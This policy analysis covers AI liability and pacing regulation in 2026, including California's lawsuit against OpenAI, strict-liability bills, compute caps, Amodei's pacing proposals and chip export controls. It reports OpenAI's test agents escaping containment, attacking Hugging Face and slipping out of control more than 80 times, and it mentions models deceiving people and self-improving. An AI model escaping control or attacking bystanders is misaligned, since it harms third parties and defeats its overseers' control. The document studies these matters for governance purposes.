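California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its civil code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

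The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled when they were not. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as a polluted river or a dangerous building, and the state can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to stop it. The alleged nuisance here is a company testing hacking software in an environment that fails to contain it.

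A breach of SB 53 could still support the state's claim, because the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to sue over business practices that break other laws. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. If the framework OpenAI published under SB 53 contained that promise, breaking it would also violate the act. But the state is seeking penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities it named.

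The smaller penalties under the older laws would reach SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million after only 200 violations by both entities, and Californian courts can count each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. The older laws also let the state seek remedies that SB 53 does not provide, including an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits, and an injunction, which is more useful than a fine if the aim is to change how OpenAI tests its models.

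The suit also suggests that the state had learned little through routine disclosure. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that became public through the lawsuit. Bonta's office sent the company an investigative subpoena on September 30 and says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but it gives officials no express right to inspect a laboratory or read its incident logs.

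Other states had also used their general powers. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states were demanding answers about the attack. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud law.

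This partly supports the case for light regulation, because ordinary law reached an AI company without a special statute. SB 53 still helped by stating that its duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them. Published safety promises also make a deception case easier to bring, though OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, two years before SB 53 became law.

But these laws applied only after OpenAI's agents had attacked somebody, and the suit followed four months later. The claims are also untested. A court will have to decide whether a brief series of break-ins amounts to a continuing nuisance, and whether OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were specific enough to mislead anyone. Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. This could weaken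 the case for an injunction. Bonta responded at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

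## Strict liability and compulsory insurance

To win its suit, California must show that OpenAI acted unlawfully or unfairly, misled the public or created a nuisance. If American law held AI developers strictly liable, Hugging Face could recover its losses from OpenAI just by proving that OpenAI's models had caused them. OpenAI's precautions would be no defence. Supporters of strict liability hope it would also prevent disasters, because a company that must pay for any harm has a reason to find the cheapest ways of avoiding it, even if officials don't know what those are.

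### Paying for harm despite taking care

Under negligence, a victim usually has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Suppose all developers use similar filters to block requests for help with weapons, and building a better one would take research that nobody has done. A developer with the usual filter has probably taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing if somebody gets past the filter, and it gains little by paying for the research. A strictly liable developer owes damages whenever the filter fails, so a better filter saves it money.

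Strict liability can also change whether a company releases a model. A model might earn its developer $50 million but cause $80 million of expected harm to outsiders even with every known precaution. The developer would still release it if liable only for negligence, but not if it had to pay for the harm under strict liability.

A commentary on SB 1047 from the Institute for Law & AI applied this reasoning to the bill's list of precautions. It argued that legislators could not be confident the listed measures would protect the public, because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, and that developers would keep looking for better measures if they bore the risk themselves.

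Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York and a senior fellow at the institute, has the most developed proposal of this kind. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm to others even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

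Judges created this category, so a court could add AI to it without waiting for a legislature. But an AI company would reply that millions of people use chatbots every day without injury, so chatbots are not dangerous enough to belong in it. Weil's argument is stronger if the activity is training and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies do.

### Why ordinary damages are too small

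In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. His summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two faults in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages (sums beyond the victim's actual loss). Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence but does not lift the limits on punitive damages.

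If a company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $50 million a year and the company $5 million. If the safeguard cost $30 million a year, the company would not buy it.

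Weil wants to collect the missing $90 million through near misses, accidents that do limited damage but could easily have been much worse. If the company expects one near miss every ten years, a court would have to add about $900 million in punitive damages each time, an amount the company could afford. That averages $90 million a year. Together with the $10 million a year the company already stands to lose on average from a catastrophe, its expected costs would equal the expected harm.

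This works only if near misses are fairly common. If the company expected one every thousand years, each award would have to be $90 billion, almost everything the company is worth. If the catastrophe came without any earlier accident, nobody would have collected damages beforehand, and if it caused human extinction, there would be no court to award them afterward.

Companies might also respond by preventing near misses without reducing the larger danger. The table applies the figures above to three possible safeguards, ignoring the small direct damage from near misses.

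| What the safeguard does | Yearly saving in expected harm | Company's saving without near-miss damages | Company's saving with near-miss damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $50 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Halves only the risk of catastrophe | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Halves only the risk of near misses | About zero | About zero | $45 million |

A company might therefore spend $40 million a year to make small accidents rarer without making the public much safer. Weil acknowledges this danger, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. That is the right test, but it requires a court to estimate how much a precaution the company didn't take would have reduced the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened.

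Awards of this size would also face obstacles in American law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, though a legislature could remove that condition. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation, and a statute can't simply override that limit. If a near miss cost its victim $5 million, Weil's $900 million would be 180 times the compensation.

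### What insurance would add

Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February at which Weil would present a version of the plan that includes compulsory insurance. The required cover would rise as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. If the company in the example had to buy $200 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, the insurer would expect to pay out $20 million a year and would charge at least that much. The company would then bear $30 million of the expected harm, and near-miss awards could fall from $900 million to $700 million.

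Compulsory insurance would also influence companies that don't believe in the danger. A developer that puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to fear a lawsuit, but it can't ignore a premium based on an insurer's estimate of one in 10,000. The insurer would want to inspect the developer's safeguards and could charge less for good ones. Unlike a government inspector, it would lose money if it inspected badly. However, an insurer can collect premiums for a rare disaster for decades before it learns that it charged too little.

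Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and a single flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. A $1 trillion claim would also exceed the combined capital in 2025 of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. If no insurer offered the required cover, the duty to insure would become a ban, and insurers would decide which models were safe enough instead of a licensing agency.

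As a compromise, Congress caps the liability of American nuclear reactor owners but requires them to buy private insurance and to pay into a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. The pool gives each owner a reason to care about the safety of other owners' reactors. But the cap leaves the public exposed to the largest losses, which are the ones Weil most wants AI developers to take into account.

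### The bills

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law combined strict liability with a permit system. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that year, liability became less popular. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the three state bills it compared had moved away from SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including liability for developers, and focused on transparency.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) was an exception. It would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model. Its main threshold came from SB 1047. A developer would be liable if the model did something that would be negligent, a tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it.

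If an AI agent asked to collect a debt hacked into a stranger's bank account to get the money, the developer would have to pay, however carefully it had trained the agent. But the developer would owe nothing if its driving software hit a pedestrian whom no careful human driver could have avoided. This is similar to the ordinary rule for employers, who pay for the negligence of their staff even if they hired and supervised them well.

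The sponsors, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson, wanted to close a gap in existing law. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) explains that a victim can sue a malicious or careless user, but has little recourse when the user did nothing wrong and the developer's negligence is hard to prove. Weil endorsed the bill as "balanced, innovation-friendly". The bill does not cover deliberate misuse, so a developer whose model helped a terrorist make a pathogen would not be strictly liable. A Senate committee set the bill aside for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

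Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced a broader federal bill that September. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) covers AI systems of every size and was prompted partly by the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. Hawley said, in remarks quoted by Reason, that the bill would allow parents and other consumers to sue when AI products harmed them or their children. They could sue over negligent design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. The bill would also make a developer strictly liable for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

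The victim would still have to prove the defect, which makes this narrower than strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. To prove negligent design, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is hard when nobody knows how to build a safer model. The bill reduces this difficulty to some extent by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred. But because its test applies to a product at the time of sale or distribution, the bill would probably not help a victim such as Hugging Face, which was harmed by a model still in testing.

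The bill partly addresses insolvency. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the business that deployed the system can be liable in its place. This would give businesses a reason to avoid developers that could not pay for accidents, though a small firm could face a claim it could not pay. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

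The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) comes closer to Weil's theory. This model bill for state legislatures declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. It applies when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously, or use a contract to pass the cost to its customers. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, which could then claim a share from the others.

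The institute argued in a one-page summary of the bill that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This is plausible for a disaster costing $10 billion, because a large developer could pay. But the company would still face an expected loss of only $10 million from the $1 trillion disaster, since the bill includes neither near-miss damages nor compulsory insurance. The bill also does not cover smaller accidents. The institute has written a companion bill that would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so that victims could use a state's existing product liability law.

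The rogue-agent attacks of 2026 revived congressional interest in liability. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had drafted the CLAIM Act, a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The threat of prison can deter an executive even when the company could never pay for the damage. But prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is even harder than proving negligence.

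When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced their outline in November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office promised civil penalties, which go to the government, but did not mention compensation for victims. The December draft makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call "an ambitious liability regime". The draft fits the Hugging Face attack better than the AI LEAD Act does, because the company was a bystander harmed by the agents' actions, whether or not anybody had sold the agents. It is less suited to misuse in which a person intends the harm.

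### Proof, secrecy and lost research

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a victim must still prove causation. If a terrorist consulted three chatbots and a textbook, it may be impossible to tell whether any one of them made the difference. A court might also decide that the terrorist's own choice was the legal cause. The evidence is better when an AI agent acts on its own on a developer's servers, because it leaves records, but the developer holds most of them and may resist handing them over, as California says OpenAI did.

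Another problem with near-miss damages is that a court must estimate the chance of a much larger disaster. In the example, the correct award would be $9 billion if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, but $90 million if it were 1 in 100,000. No expert can yet say which is right, so Weil's proposal depends on the same unknown probability as the case for licensing. Supporters can fairly reply that the present system also relies on an estimate, because refusing punitive damages treats the uncompensated part of the risk as zero.

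Large awards would also give companies a reason to hide accidents. OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and a company facing a $900 million award for a near miss would be less willing to admit this. Many failures inside a laboratory hurt no outsider, so nobody has grounds to sue. Liability therefore needs reporting rules and whistleblower protection so that courts learn about the cases that matter.

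The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that a model's original developer knows little about how others use it, and argued that whoever controls each stage should be responsible for that stage. This argument is reasonable for open-weight models but weaker for models on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor requests and cut off a dangerous customer. Rhode Island's bill already excused the developer when a user or an intermediary should have foreseen the harm.

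The coalition also feared that the state would lose access to advanced models used in science and medicine. Strict liability can discourage useful work because a developer pays for the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefit. If a hospital uses a free model to find a new drug, the developer may earn nothing. The Future of Life Institute's bill would exempt universities but make developers who publish a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. That might end the open release of the most capable models, which some advocates would welcome.

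People who take catastrophic risk seriously disagree about how much to rely on the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung (the lead author of the 2023 paper on licensing) argued that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability addresses the central problem directly. His argument is persuasive for harms that a company could pay for, because the developer is better placed than an official to reduce them. For the largest disasters, however, it relies on near-miss damages and compulsory insurance. The Rhode Island, Durbin–Hawley and Future of Life Institute bills contain neither, and with strict liability alone, van der Merwe and his co-authors have the better case.

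### Anthropic's position since 2025

Anthropic has not asked for strict liability. In 2024 it wanted courts to judge a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe, which is a form of negligence liability. Its transparency outline of July 2025 did not include liability, but in 2026 the company twice opposed shielding developers from lawsuits.

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The bill would protect frontier developers from liability when their models contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported that the protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A negligent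 developer that had published those reports would therefore be protected. The Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability for much the same disasters.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told Fortune (2026) that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller accidents, but the objection was sound. Negligence is the ordinary standard for accidents, and the bill would have removed it for the worst ones in exchange for reports that California already required large developers to publish. Anthropic would have enjoyed the same protection as OpenAI, so its opposition is fairly good evidence of what it believes.

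A Senate bill from June 2025 also proposed immunity from civil liability for certain AI developers, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025).

Anthropic (2026) took a more general position in the policy framework it published in June. It wrote that complying with a federal safety law should not give a company "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. The Illinois bill would have created a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it follows certain steps. Anthropic also wanted any federal law to preserve claims under state statutes and the common law (rules that judges have developed case by case), so a developer that complied with that law could still lose a negligence case.

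In that framework, Anthropic proposed neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance for developers. The framework would preserve each state's existing liability law, under which the victims of most AI accidents must prove negligence. It would also leave Rhode Island's bill in force if the state passed it, but Anthropic has not asked any state to pass such a law.

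## Limits on computing power and on the pace of development

Under strict liability, a company could build as powerful a model as it liked if it were willing to pay for the damage. Some safety advocates instead propose a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power anybody may use to train or run an AI model. The laws and bills described so far mostly use a FLOP figure to decide which developers have duties, whereas a cap forbids exceeding the figure. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, but since September 2026 he has asked for limits on its pace.

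### Why advocates aim at computing power

A frontier model needs skilled people, data, algorithms and chips. People change employers, and anyone can copy data or an algorithm in minutes, but chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Officials could start tracing the chips from the sales records of a few firms. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a city.

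The amount of computation in a training run is a matter of multiplication:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Chips never run at full capacity, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. The table gives approximate times for other numbers of the same chips.

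| Training compute | 16 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5,000 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A cap on computing power is attractive mainly because inspectors can check compliance without seeing the model. If they know how many chips a company has and how long it has had them, they can work out the largest training run it could have completed. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for a model's tendency to deceive people. Licensing relies on safety tests that are still poor, and near-miss damages rely on a probability that nobody knows. The drawback of a cap is that computing power is only a proxy for danger, so it forbids harmless models along with dangerous ones.

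### Three proposals for a ceiling

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. He wants to stop anyone from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, because he thinks people could not control it. His essay proposes capping computing power at 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. Companies would have to record the computing power they used, and regulators would check the records. Security features built into the chips would stop large clusters from working without regular authorisation. Both caps would stay until countries agreed to lift them. Below the caps, Aguirre would rely on tiered safety rules and strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

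No model publicly known in March 2025 had used 10^27 FLOP. The cap would therefore have allowed all known models and blocked only the next one or two increases in computing power.

The previous October, the London campaign group ControlAI had published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The group hopes this is long enough to build international institutions and develop a science for predicting what AI systems will do. Besides limiting compute, the plan would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems capable of breaking out of the environment they run in. National regulators would license large training runs and data centres. A treaty would then create an international commission to oversee common compute thresholds, and only a laboratory run jointly by the member countries could exceed the highest one. ControlAI expects regulators to lower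 the thresholds as algorithms improve.

The strictest of the three is the draft international agreement that MIRI, the Berkeley institute, published in November 2025. It would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP and limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing models that were safe, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

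MIRI wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that verifies the agreement, using its own technical staff and help from national intelligence agencies. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a group of 16 would take about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. The agreement would last until the coalition decided that AI development could proceed without risking catastrophe.

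Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. His cap is the sensible one if today's models are still some way from being dangerous, because it preserves most of the benefits people already get from AI. But it is too high if one more improvement in algorithms could make a model of 2025 size uncontrollable.

### Whether a cap would hold

Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers would need only one-eighth as much computing power for the same performance after two years. After five years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models about as good as those that needed 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap began.

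ControlAI would keep lowering the cap to offset progress. To cancel out five years of progress, governments would have to reduce a cap of 10^24 operations to about 5.5 × 10^21, which 16 chips could perform in ten days. By then they would be policing small businesses and university departments. MIRI would ban the research itself, including work on more efficient training. This would deal with the cause, but it would restrict liberty much more, and inspectors would find research harder to monitor than chips.

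Advocates can also reply that researchers need large experiments to discover which algorithms work, so a cap on computing power would slow the algorithmic improvements that make the cap less effective. This is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimate comes from years in which companies were buying chips as fast as they could. No one knows how much a cap would slow this research, and AI systems now do a growing share of it.

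Developers could also evade a cap by spreading their training across many places. A hundred groups of 16 chips, each just small enough to escape MIRI's monitoring, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down a great deal, but even at a tenth of the speed they would need only six months. A cap on total training compute makes this illegal, but authorities would still have to detect it. Advocates therefore want governments to track chips from the factory onwards. A register of every sale would make it hard to buy 1,600 advanced chips secretly, but it would miss many of the chips already sold.

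A cap may give the lead to countries that refuse to join it. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a pause. Supporters reply that few countries are well placed to train frontier models, and that a coalition including the United States and China could restrict the supply of chips to everyone else. This argument holds only once both have joined. Until then, an American cap would mainly bind American companies, unless export controls kept enough chips out of China.

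Caps on training also don't cover the large amount of computing now used to run models. Developers can often get better answers by letting a trained model work on a problem for longer, and they can run thousands of copies at once. A cap on training would not have limited how many agents OpenAI could run in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Aguirre's second cap addresses this, but his limit is high. If one copy of a model needs 10^13 operations a second to write at a useful speed, a system using 10^20 could run ten million copies. A regulator could set a lower limit, but would then have to decide when many agents count as one system. The monitoring in MIRI's draft covers large groups of chips whatever they are doing, so inspectors could notice such a system, but it doesn't restrict most uses of existing models.

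A cap could be useful despite these objections, for example by delaying the most dangerous models by five years. The objections do show that a cap is a way of gaining time, and that its supporters need a plan for using that time. ControlAI and MIRI accept this, as does Amodei, who has a much shorter delay in mind.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of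 hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study these dangers. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two", he wrote, they could greatly reduce the risk.

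Amodei proposed to get there in three steps, not necessarily in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. Anthropic immediately committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

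Anthropic's legislative proposals did not include pacing at first, and the draft bill that leaked in October left it out. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained that the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

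Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements, two of which concern speed. One is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could increase substantially. The other, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, is a set of capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This would give the if-then structure of the Responsible Scaling Policy the force of law.

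Anthropic also chose to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, though it may use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer. The company also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling this six-week delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. According to Parekh, Amodei described the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

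### What a waiting period would change

Unlike a compute cap, a waiting period sets no upper limit, so models can still become as powerful as their developers can make them, only later. It also sets a company back by less than its full length, because the company can keep using its older model while it waits. If the new model would double the speed of research, 60 days of work with the old model achieves as much as 30 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait sets the company back 30 days. If the new model would make research ten times faster, the setback is 54 days. The rule therefore sensibly causes little delay when AI contributes little to research and much more when self-improvement takes off.

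However, it is harder to enforce than a cap. A company could make many small improvements and say that no single model was significantly better than the last. Evaluators would also have to judge what each piece of research was for. A model that finds errors in training software may help make the next model both safer and more capable. Counting chips would not settle such questions, so Amodei's plan depends heavily on having evaluators inside the company.

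### How advocates and others responded

Sam Altman agreed with the September essay within hours and promised to accept independent evaluators too, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Within days, however, President Trump opposed the step that needed government support. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he rejected the idea as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

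Advocates of stopping AI development thought Amodei had asked for far too little. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had taken the first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised this to 85 km/h, and said the driver ought to stop. He assumed that six more generations of models would pass before Anthropic lost control of its AI, so six 14-day waits would delay that loss of control by 84 days.

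On the same assumption, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would be so valuable. That is an upper limit, because work with older models would continue. Häggström's complaint about the voluntary wait is fair, but it applies less to the law Amodei wants. Häggström acknowledges the longer period but objects that Anthropic won't adopt it unless its competitors must do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei replies in effect that Anthropic can do more good by staying in the race and setting an example, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

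Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the value of that example. He agrees with parts of the legislative outline, including its protection of state laws. But he considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading it does not justify racing towards superintelligence.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, welcomed the admission that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei's worries had not been enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors have an effect only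 because serious government penalties back them up. This was a good criticism of the September commitment. The November outline partly addresses it by proposing a law and the power to block both releases and internal training.

### Pace limits in the SAFE AI Act

Two days after Amodei's second essay, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a draft that goes further than he did in some respects. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. The draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, to require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

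Since computing power is an input, CAISI could apparently use this authority to impose something like a compute cap without another vote in Congress. It could also set bounds too generous to have any effect. Amodei's outline gives a starting figure of 60 to 90 days, and the caps from Aguirre and MIRI specify exact numbers, but the draft lets officials choose the limits. They could adjust them as algorithms improve, which a fixed cap would not allow, but the result would depend on who runs the agency.

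Limits on capabilities would need a unit of measurement. Scores on a particular test are a poor choice, because a company can train for the test, and scores stop rising once models get nearly everything right. Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI with proposing a metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But a model can become much better at hacking without becoming much better at predicting text in general. Limits on inputs are easier to check, but better algorithms can still make models more capable with the same inputs.

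The pace limits would fill a gap in the bill's emergency powers. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described those powers as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but by the time officials could prove such a danger, a company might already have used the model to build a better one. Pace limits could take effect earlier. But because of the act's 18-month delay, CAISI could not have limited any developer's pace before June 2028 even if Congress had passed the act in December 2026. That would probably be too late for the danger that worried Amodei in September.

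## Anthropic's case for strict chip export controls

The United States tries to slow Chinese AI companies by restricting the chips and chipmaking machines that China can buy. Limiting the pace of American companies does not have that effect. Anthropic has wanted tighter export restrictions since at least January 2025, including in the months when it asked for domestic rules requiring little more than disclosure.

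### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Companies need a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to the best chips, meaning it will normally refuse.

BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The newer Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000. Since 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have required a licence. BIS also looks at performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that a company can't avoid the rule by selling the same computing power as several smaller chips.

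The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how these measures developed as Nvidia redesigned its chips in response to export restrictions. After BIS restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, the company reduced their data transfer speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these chip types for its language model. BIS restricted the modified chips a year after the first restrictions, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates more slowly but is well suited to running AI models.

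The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on chip exports to China in January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its Blackwell chips do not. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The seller must show that the exports will not delay orders for American customers, and may send China at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships to customers in the United States.

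The controls on chipmaking machines go further than those on chips, because without the machines China can't make good chips itself. They cover extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and some of the older deep ultraviolet machines. Since the main suppliers are Dutch and Japanese, Washington negotiated similar restrictions with their governments. Washington also claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. But many machine sales are restricted only for particular factories or companies. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called for far wider bans covering all of China.

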